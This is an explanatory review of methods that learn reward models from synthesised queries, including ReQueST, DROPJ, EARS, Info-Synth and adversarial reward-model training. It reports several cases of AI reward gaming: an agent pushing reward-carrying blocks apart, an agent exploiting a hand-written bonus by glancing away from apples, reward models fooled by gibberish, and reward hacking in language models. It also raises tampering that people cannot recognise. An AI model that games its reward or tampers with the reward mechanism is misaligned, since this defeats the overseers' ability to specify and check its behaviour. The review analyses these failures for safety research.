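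### Collecting apples near a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues tested the argument with real people in 2022. Their agent moves around a simulated 3D arena, which it sees in the first person as colour images of 96 × 72 pixels. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds).

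One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the side. The other has two red blocks that the agent must not touch. Each version comes in three sizes, and the danger is closer to the apples in smaller arenas.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours recording behaviour for the dynamics model, producing 15,000 trajectories with about 10 million frames. They were told to explore as thoroughly as possible, not just to eat apples, and to be very careful not to fall off or touch the blocks, though they still had some accidents.

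Once the dynamics model was ready, people judged imagined behaviour in two rounds. In the first, one contractor spent eight hours drawing reward curves over 500 clips generated from random actions. For the second, the researchers trained a reward model on these curves and used it to synthesise another 200 clips, 100 with the highest predicted reward they could find and 100 with the lowest. One contractor labelled these in two hours. Each clip had 50 frames, a little under a second of behaviour.

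The study tests whether people can teach an agent by judging imagined behaviour. It provides no evidence that disagreement between reward models is a good way to find questions, because it did not use disagreement or novelty to choose any of its clips.

The contractors followed detailed rules. They drew the curve at 0 if no apple was visible, raised it to 10 as the agent got very close to one, and dropped it to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, even if there was an apple nearby. The researchers then rescaled these values to between −1 and 1. The study shows that people can apply a given definition of danger to imagined video, but not that they would notice a danger nobody had told them about.

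The rule was to draw 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow. A harmless view of a wall also got 0, so an accident that the dynamics model rendered badly would have counted as neutral.

### How safe the agent was

In the cliff arena, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors who recorded the behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

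The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. R2D2 learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. An agent that moved at random ate one apple on average and fell off in about half its episodes.

R2D2 had the advantage of receiving the true rewards, 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. Penalties of −5 and −10 might have made it more careful, but it failed to learn the task with either. R2D2 is also not designed for safety, so the comparison shows how dangerous ordinary trial and error is, not how ReQueST compares with other safe methods. Rahtz and colleagues say a useful comparison would be with an agent that learns a safety constraint from people and tries to violate it as little as possible.

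To test whether training requires examples of accidents, the researchers removed every trajectory with an accident from the recordings. They retrained the dynamics model, had contractors draw new curves over its clips, and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, near the cliff and among the blocks.

This is good evidence for recording careful people, but it depends on how the contractors labelled danger. They drew −10 when the agent was *too close* to the edge, and people can approach an edge without falling off. The dynamics model therefore only had to generate views of the edge from nearby, which its training data covered, and never had to generate a fall.

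### The form of the answers and their number

Another variant replaced the reward curves with the original ReQueST labels: "good" for eating an apple, "unsafe" for being near the edge or a block, and "neutral" for everything else. The agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently, about as well as random movement does. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A reward curve avoids this problem because it also includes reward for getting closer to an apple.

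But the curves introduced another problem. They reward the agent for being near an apple, so the best policy would be to walk up to one and stand there. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100, which the agent receives if the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This is meant to detect an apple disappearing because the agent has eaten it. Standing next to an apple for a whole 100-step plan earns at most

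$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{k-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 63,$$

so eating a nearby apple is worth more.

The bonus also makes danger matter less relative to apples. The reward near a block is about −1 per step, so a whole plan spent next to one loses only about 63. If two plans both reach an apple, the agent will choose the one that avoids the blocks. But if the only sampled plan that reaches an apple quickly also passes a block, it will probably still score higher than a plan that stays away. The bonus therefore partly reversed the contractors' instructions, which said that avoiding danger was more important than eating apples.

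Rahtz and colleagues also trained reward models on different fractions of the 700 curves. Performance stopped improving at about 250 curves, which would take roughly three and a half hours to draw at the contractors' average pace. Recording behaviour for the dynamics model took 160 hours. Even a perfect method for choosing questions could therefore have saved only a few hours of human work in this study, unless it also worked with a worse dynamics model.

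It is unclear how much the 200 synthesised clips contributed, because no baseline replaced them with more random clips and the fractions in the scaling test mixed both kinds.

### Blocks that carry the reward

The red blocks represent a danger called *tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that gives it rewards. The environment communicates a reward of r by placing the two blocks r metres further apart than their normal distance of about one metre. If the agent pushes one of the blocks, the environment puts it back on the next step, but if the agent pushes the other, the distance stays wrong for the rest of the episode.

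R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible. This gave it high rewards until the end of the episode, and it could no longer detect whether eating an apple earned a reward. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task in these arenas, but its agents touched the blocks more often than they fell off the cliff. This is because the blocks are hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

This result is weaker evidence of a defence against tampering than it seems. ReQueST's agent gets its rewards from the reward model, not from the distance between the blocks, so it gains nothing by moving them. For this agent, the blocks are just obstacles that people have marked as bad. Separating the agent from the reward mechanism is an advantage, but a harder test would let the agent gain from tampering and check whether people's labels were enough to stop it.

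### What went wrong

The dynamics model caused many of the failures. Apples flickered in and out of existence as the agent moved, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. People therefore struggled to judge the distance to an apple and drew curves of different heights for similar situations. The reward model's predictions also fluctuated with the images. The bonus triggered only when the prediction crossed exact thresholds, so small errors could prevent it.

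The agent also hacked the bonus. It walked up to an apple, which raised the predicted reward, and then turned sharply away so that the apple left its view and the prediction dropped. It could look back and repeat this, collecting the bonus of 100 each time without eating anything. Rahtz and colleagues conclude that the reward model should have had some memory, since no single image can show that an apple has just disappeared.

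They could not fix the dynamics model just by collecting more data. In a separate test with up to 100,000 trajectories of random actions, the predictions improved smoothly with more data, but the shimmering remained even with the largest dataset. They suspect the model's design was the main limitation. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a 15-second episode.

Ideally, the researchers would have checked the finished agent in the learned simulator before letting it act, but their simulations did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. The reward model's error on held-out curves also poorly predicted the agent's performance. They therefore chose the reward model's settings by testing the resulting agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application. The count of training accidents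 includes only the contractors' accidents, so it omits any falls during these tests. The near-zero figure therefore depends on engineers being able to find good settings some other way.

### Porcelain cups and invisible tampering

The agent learned about the cliff from near misses, but some dangers come without near misses. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its grip, and a moment later it is too late to save it. Recordings of careful people will not include any drops, even if they show thousands of firm grips.

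One solution is to record drops of plastic cups and hope that the dynamics model generalises. It might not need to generalise very far. A model trained on plastic cups may wrongly show a porcelain cup bouncing, but the person only has to see the cup leave the robot's hand to mark the clip as unsafe. The method assumes that people can recognise danger, and in this case they know that porcelain can break when dropped.

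Alternatively, the robot may never need to learn about drops. If it gets high rewards for carrying the cup with its grip closed, it may stay close enough to that behaviour to avoid dropping it. This would not have worked in the arena with the blocks, because they stood between the agent and the apples and the agent had to learn to avoid them.

Careful recordings are also hard to obtain for some tasks. Twenty contractors can learn to walk around an arena in an afternoon, but few people can fly a helicopter safely. Recordings for aerobatics would have to include the manoeuvres themselves, because the helicopter behaves differently during them than in ordinary exploratory flights.

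Tampering is a more serious problem for the third premise. The contractors could recognise it because the blocks were bright red and the instructions said not to touch them. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that are harmful because people cannot recognise them. A synthesised clip of such behaviour would look good to the person, who would give it a high reward. Asking about more clips would only make the reward model more confident in this error. Rahtz and colleagues think that solving this problem requires progress on *scalable oversight*, which means methods for helping people judge behaviour that they could not evaluate unaided.

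### Letting a person drive in the simulation

Kazantzidis and colleagues keep the imagined behaviour but drop the search for informative clips. They object that ReQueST's cycle of synthesising clips, collecting labels and retraining takes a lot of computation, and that the person has to stay available throughout. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes with the arrow keys. The person is supposed to seek out unusual situations and have accidents on purpose. The system then cuts these drives into clips and shows people random pairs of them.

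For each pair, the person says whether the first clip is safe and whether the second is. Only if both are safe does the system ask which is better. It turns the answers into a target μ, the probability that the reward model should assign to a preference for the first clip. With the weights they suggest, the targets are:

| First clip | Second clip | Target μ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe and better | Safe | 0.75 |
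| Safe | Equally good | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.5 |

If the person prefers the second clip, the target is 0.25 or 0 instead.

Under the usual formula for comparisons, the prediction matches the target when the difference between the clips' total rewards is

$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

A target of 0.75 requires a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, while a target of 1 pushes the rewards apart without limit. Safety therefore outweighs speed. The last row of the table treats brushing the grass and driving straight off the road as equally bad, which is a weakness. A more detailed version lets people name the danger, so that hitting another car can be treated as worse than driving over a pothole.

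Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way prioritise safety. In the proof, when the model predicts 0.5 (no preference), a target of 1 has twice as strong an effect on its prediction as a target of 0.75. This is a good reason to expect safer behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will be safe.

They tested DROPJ with real users on the car-racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. They explain that a program could not have replaced the users because the game's true reward function does not apply to imagined images. They report that having a person drive in the simulator greatly reduced computation and sometimes improved the agent's performance. Comparisons led to better performance than other kinds of feedback. The questions about safety could make the agent significantly safer, though they sometimes worsened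 its performance or other aspects of its safety.

This suggests that people can be a good source of informative behaviour, at least if they already know where the dangers are. But they produce all the drives before there is a reward model, so they cannot target its mistakes. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward can find behaviour that the model overrates and that no person would think of trying. Kazantzidis and colleagues also write that ReQueST does not address safety in deployment. That claim seems too strong, since people label unsafe behaviour so that the deployed agent will avoid it.

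### Video models that test robots

The simulators in these experiments are small, and much better ones now exist. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Veo 2, a video generator from Google DeepMind, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show during a given series of movements. They used it to test eight versions of the robot's policy on five tasks, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks but underestimated how often they succeeded.

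It also worked after some changes to the scene. The researchers edited the first image to add a new object or a distracting soft toy, or to change the background, and then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The policies were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

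They then looked for unsafe behaviour. In one edited scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when instructed to grab the block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. Editing the first image also lets a simulation start from a situation nobody has recorded, which ReQueST's car-racing queries could not do.

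These examples support the premise that a model can simulate danger, but they don't measure how many real dangers the simulator would miss or how many false ones it would produce. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere. Their videos last eight seconds, and they consider generating consistent videos of a minute or more an unsolved problem.

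Other work gives similar reasons for caution. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that when a robot handles objects, small errors can quickly grow into hallucinations and make policy rankings inconsistent. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses imagined behaviour for training only after checking that it matches the robot's commands.

*RoboTrustBench* (2026) tests whether video models refuse to depict harmful robot behaviour. Given an instruction to attack someone with a racket, Kling 2.6 produced a coherent attack, while Cosmos-14B showed the robot grasping the racket badly and the racket bending out of shape. The benchmark counts the coherent attack as a safety failure, which makes sense if a robot will act on the video. For query synthesis, however, the coherent attack would be more useful, because a person could recognise it and label it as unsafe. A simulator that refused to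 show harmful behaviour could not be used to collect such labels.

People's judgements play little part in how these robot systems learn. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a robot policy trains inside a video model, and GPT-4o judges from the imagined frames whether the task is complete. *VLAW* uses a smaller vision-language model to do this. In *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot imagines the outcomes of its possible actions and retreats if they all look too risky, but the risk filter learns from hazards labelled by a data pipeline. Automated judges are cheap, but the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) warns that they can hallucinate too, which would give the robot misleading rewards.

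Unlike ReQueST and DROPJ, none of these systems learns its reward from people's judgements of imagined video. The Veo study comes closest, because people scored each imagined video as a success or a failure. But it used the scores only to evaluate finished policies, and Choromanski and colleagues plan to have a vision-language model do the scoring.

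## Synthesising queries without a learned dynamics model

ReQueST needs a dynamics model to predict where actions lead, but not to score or label a state. A system can do without a learned dynamics model if it can show people an outcome directly, or if the outcome of each choice is already known. For example, ReQueST's digit task doesn't need one because a single image has no next state. Several newer methods also avoid learning a dynamics model, but use more complicated queries.

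### Comparing imagined totals

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* introduces EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), which reduces each imagined trajectory to a short list of totals. For example, a query about pandemic rules might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The query leaves out how either situation came about.

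Two copies of the language model Gemini 3 produce the list, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, keep the objectives that can be measured from the agent's observations, and write a Python function, or *feature*, for each one. They also guess the likely range of each feature's total over a run. For example, a feature that stays between 0 and 1 has a total between 0 and 192 over the 192 steps of the pandemic task. To imagine a trajectory, the system draws each total at random from its range, independently of the others.

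EARS needs no states or actions because its reward function is a weighted sum of the features. A run with feature totals Φ has a total reward of w·Φ, so two runs with the same totals have the same reward even if their states and actions differ.

The system draws many pairs and asks about the one on which the reward models disagree most. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, it measures disagreement by the variance across an ensemble of ten models,

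$$f(\Phi_1, \Phi_2) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[p_i(\Phi_1 \text{ over } \Phi_2)\big],$$

where p_i is the probability that the judge prefers the first option according to model i. Christiano and colleagues scored pairs of clips in the same way.

If the judge never makes mistakes, the system can consider every list of weights that fits the answers so far, instead of a sample of ten models. It calculates the smallest and largest differences in total reward that these weights allow:

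$$\ell = \min_w\, w\cdot(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2), \qquad u = \max_w\, w\cdot(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2).$$

The pair's score is u − ℓ if ℓ and u have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the weight on critical cases to between −1 and −0.5, and the weight on strictness to between −0.4 and −0.1. Option 1 has one more unit of critical cases than option 2 and two fewer units of strictness. The difference in reward lies between −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. Option 1 has the higher reward under some weights and option 2 under others, so the pair's score is the width of this range, 1.1. If option 1 instead has three more units of critical cases and one fewer of strictness, the difference lies between −2.9 and −1.1. This range is wider, but option 2 has the higher reward under all the weights, so the system would learn nothing from the answer and the score is 0.

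The score is biased towards extreme comparisons. Doubling both differences in the first pair doubles its score to 2.2, although the answer would rule out the same weights.

The two options in a pair may differ in at most two features. The researchers chose this rule in advance because they expected it to make the comparisons easier, but did not test it. It should lose little information if the reward is a weighted sum, because the trade-off between two features then doesn't depend on the others.

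### How well the totals worked

The paper tests EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each task has two versions with different true reward functions. The score compares how the learned and true reward functions rank 500 real runs, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The table gives averages over three repetitions for four of the six versions. In the first two columns of results, a language model received a description of the objectives that a careful person could have written, and either wrote a reward function directly or labelled EARS's comparisons. In the last column, the labels came from the true reward function, with some random mistakes.

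| Objective | Reward function written directly | EARS, labels from a language model | EARS, 2,000 labels from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, loose and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Highway: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

EARS was less successful on the other two versions. One highway objective combined speed with safe distances and smooth driving. EARS scored close to zero on it with labels from a language model, compared with 0.27 for direct writing. The other pandemic objective added a penalty for tightening the rules when few people are infected. EARS scored 0.73 on it with labels from the true reward function, but only 0.32 with labels from a language model, even when the description included exact trade-offs.

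The results with the true reward function may be too optimistic. That function scores single steps, so the researchers had to fit a second function to judge lists of totals. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 runs they used for the test, so the simulated judge already contained information about the test runs.

EARS also needed far fewer labels than a neural network trained on comparisons of real runs. But the network was trained on randomly chosen pairs and had to learn far more than a few weights, so this result doesn't show that imagined runs are more informative.

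A more informative test replaced the designed features with the environment's raw observations (96 in the insulin task). The two insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The paper attributes the drop to the reward models disagreeing about irrelevant observations, which led the system to waste its questions on them. Much of EARS's success therefore seems to come from the language models' choice of features.

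None of these tests involved training an agent on the learned reward function. An agent might find behaviour unlike any of the 500 runs and exploit the reward function there. It would also need a simulator, a dynamics model or real experience to learn how to act, so EARS removes the need for dynamics only while people are answering questions.

### Can impossible cases teach anything?

Because EARS draws the totals independently, many combinations are impossible, such as an epidemic with no restrictions and no new infections. According to the paper, comparing such cases can still be useful, and this follows from its assumptions. If the judge prefers option 1, then w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) must be positive, which restricts the weights in the same way whether or not either option could happen. Similarly, the single jump into the trap on ReQueST's map was useful because the judge could understand it even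 though it was impossible.

But the argument fails if the person's preferences are not a weighted sum. Suppose someone's dislike of critical cases grows with the square of their number. Real outcomes range from 0 to 2 units, while the imagined ones go up to 10. Going from 0 to 10 units adds 100 to the dislike, or 10 per unit, while going from 0 to 2 adds 4, or 2 per unit. Weights learned from the extreme cases would make the agent accept about five times as much lockdown as the person would to prevent a realistic number of cases.

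People may also add their own explanation to an impossible case. Someone who reads that there are no restrictions and hardly any infections may assume that the epidemic is over, and so answer a different question from the one intended. The paper leaves the question of whether people can judge such cases meaningfully to a future study. A program gave every answer in the paper's experiments, so the results support the mathematical part of the claim but not the part about people.

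Missing features are a more basic problem. If the language models don't list a danger, none of EARS's queries can include it. A simulation can show a danger that nobody thought to name, though the person still has to recognise it.

### Calculating the best pair

EARS has to score many random pairs to find a good one. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad et al., 2026) introduces Info-Synth, which calculates the best pair almost directly. Info-Synth represents each option, such as a list of settings for a robot's controller, as a point in space. It assumes that the person has an ideal point w and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The system's belief about w is a normal distribution centred on its current estimate, μ.

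They also propose a new model of the judge, whose error about each option grows in proportion to that option's squared distance from w. The probability of choosing option p over option q is

$$P(p \text{ over } q) = F\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right),$$

where σ₀ sets how error-prone the judge is and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0.

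Info-Synth looks for the pair with the most mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if w were known. The uncertainty about the answer is greatest when both answers are equally likely, so Info-Synth places p and q on opposite sides of μ, at the same distance. Every possible w then has an equally probable mirror image on the other side of μ that favours the other option just as strongly.

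Many pairs are centred on μ, including two identical options, so the system also has to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the judge. For a given w, the judge is more reliable when one option is clearly closer than the other. If p = μ + x and q = μ − x, the difference between the squared distances is

$$\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2 = 4\,x\cdot(w-\mu).$$

For a fixed length of x, this difference is largest on average when x points in the direction where the system is most uncertain about w. If the system is much less certain about a robot's preferred speed than about its preferred height, the two options should differ in speed.

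The remaining choice is the distance r from μ to each option. If r is close to 0, the options are almost identical and the judge has to guess. As r becomes very large, the difference between the squared distances grows in proportion to r, but the judge's errors grow in proportion to r², so the judge again has to guess. The best distance is in between, roughly the square root of the total variance in the belief about w, so the options move closer together as the system learns. Info-Synth finds the exact value with a numerical search over r alone.

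Suppose a person's ideal speed for a robot is equally likely to be 4 or 6 metres per second, so μ is 5. With σ₀ at 0.5 and the logistic function as F, three possible questions give these results:

| Speeds to compare | Chance that the judge picks the closer one | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 63% | 0.05 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 0 and 10 | 73% | 0.16 bits |

A common alternative treats the judge as more reliable when the squared distances differ more, so it would favour 0 and 10. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that very different options lack a common basis for comparison. This is plausible for two unrelated essays but less so for two speeds. The researchers don't test whether people's mistakes follow their formula.

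In tests on synthetic data, the ideal points and the options were random points in spaces with several dimensions, and a program answered 100 questions in each of five trials. Info-Synth estimated the ideal point better than random questions did, and better than methods that could only choose pairs from 500 existing points. It also did better than an earlier synthesis method when the judge was fairly noisy, but the two were very similar when the judge was almost perfect. This comparison favours Info-Synth because the earlier method assumes a different model of the judge.

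Info-Synth represented each summary of a Reddit post as a point with 128 coordinates. An arbitrary point has no text that a person could read, so the system could not use its ideal pair of points as a question. Instead, it shortlisted existing pairs of summaries close to the ideal pair and calculated the mutual information only for those. For a person with 1,874 recorded comparisons, it predicted preferences about as well as a system that scored every available pair, and it chose each question much faster.

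The robot test involved tuning three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot corrects its position and direction while following a path. An automated judge, which occasionally made mistakes, compared settings by how closely the robot followed the path. Info-Synth learned good settings from the fewest comparisons overall, though choosing from a pool of candidate settings worked about as well in some cases.

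Info-Synth can choose two lists of settings without any knowledge of dynamics, but someone still has to see how the robot behaves with each. Here, a hand-written simulator produced that behaviour. The method also assumes that there is a single ideal point and that options get steadily worse with distance from it. This suits controller settings, but it could not represent ReQueST's map, where the person's judgement changes abruptly at the edge of the trap.

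### Searching for disagreement in text

Language models need no learned dynamics model because adding a word simply produces a longer text. The difficult part is finding a text that exposes a mistake in a reward model.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to do this with a method called Adv-RM. It looks for responses that a target reward model, R₁, scores highly and a second reward model, R₂, scores poorly. The generator's own reward is

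$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T,\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

T is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The researchers tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

The large λ stops the generator from finding responses that both models score above average but by different amounts. Suppose both models give ordinary responses an average score of 0. Response A gets 4 from R₁ and 1 from R₂, while response B gets 1 and −1. The models differ more on A, but both score it above average. With λ at 10, the generator's reward is 4 − 10 = −6 for A and 1 + 10 = 11 for B, so it learns to produce responses like B.

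The method found strange weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Four people compared these responses with ordinary ones without knowing which method had produced each. They confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

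These people only checked the attacks and provided no training labels. To improve a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with an ordinary one that R₁ rates above average, and automatically label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking set in. The process took about three times as much computation as standard training. Adding more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to each other.

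### Two language models in opposition

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) synthesises both sides of a comparison. One language model, the Leader, answers a prompt. Another, the Follower, reads the answer and writes an alternative to maximise the variance in the predictions of five preference models. The Leader learns to write answers for which the Follower can't create much disagreement. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A penalty discourages both players from drifting too far from their original language model, and has much the same purpose as ReQueST's plausibility term.

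A third language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provided all the labels in place of people. On 37,614 existing comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction differed from its label 24.3% of the time. This rose to 40.6% among the tenth of comparisons on which the members' predictions varied most. Disagreement between members was therefore a useful sign of error, although the ensemble still matched the label on most of these comparisons.

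The researchers then compared the trained pair of language models with the same pair before training. They set a variance threshold that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons above the variance threshold | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Comparisons above the threshold on which the ensemble was wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All comparisons on which the ensemble was wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

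Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both above the threshold and wrong. But if people's time is the main constraint, the share of errors among the comparisons they label matters more. The ensemble was wrong on 29.7% of the trained pair's comparisons above the threshold, but on 34.3% of all the untrained pair's comparisons. Labelling random comparisons from the untrained pair would therefore have exposed more errors per label. Formenti and colleagues report the untrained pair's higher overall error rate and caution that their example is specific.

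They also found that a measure that detects errors well can be a bad objective for a search. On the existing comparisons, an average ensemble prediction close to 50% was a better sign of error than high variance. But a Follower that maximised this uncertainty could do so by copying the Leader's answer, since every preference model gives 50% when the two answers are identical. Volume removal fails in the same way when it selects a query that compares a trajectory with itself. A Follower that maximised variance would gain nothing by copying, because the variance is zero for identical answers.

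The Stackelberg method is meant to find comparisons for people to label, but the paper doesn't have people label them or retrain the preference models. It therefore doesn't show whether those labels would improve the models.

### Asking and assuming

When two reward models disagree about a response, either could be wrong, and asking a person can show which. Adv-RM instead assumes that the high score is wrong. This assumption is reasonable for gibberish and removes the need for human labels, but it fails when a response is unusual and good.

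Suppose one reward model predicts a second goal in the upper right of ReQueST's map and another predicts a trap there. A person could resolve the disagreement with one label, but Adv-RM's rule would label the place as bad whether it held a goal or a trap. If it holds a goal, the new reward models trained on that label may all learn the same mistake, and disagreement between them will no longer reveal it.

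If both reward models learned from the same answers, the assumed labels also contain no new information about what people want, because they are calculated from the models' predictions. The method does add a general assumption that unfamiliar responses with high scores are bad. This assumption can make a reward model more robust, but it cannot teach the model a preference that people have not yet expressed.

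The assumption held for 79% of pairs in the least favourable human check. At that rate, people would not support about 210 of 1,000 labels. Some of these labels might be harmless, because the annotators could also say that two responses were equally good.

Neither method can find a mistake that all its reward models share, as Bukharin et al. and Formenti et al. acknowledge. ReQueST can catch some of these mistakes by synthesising queries with high predicted reward.
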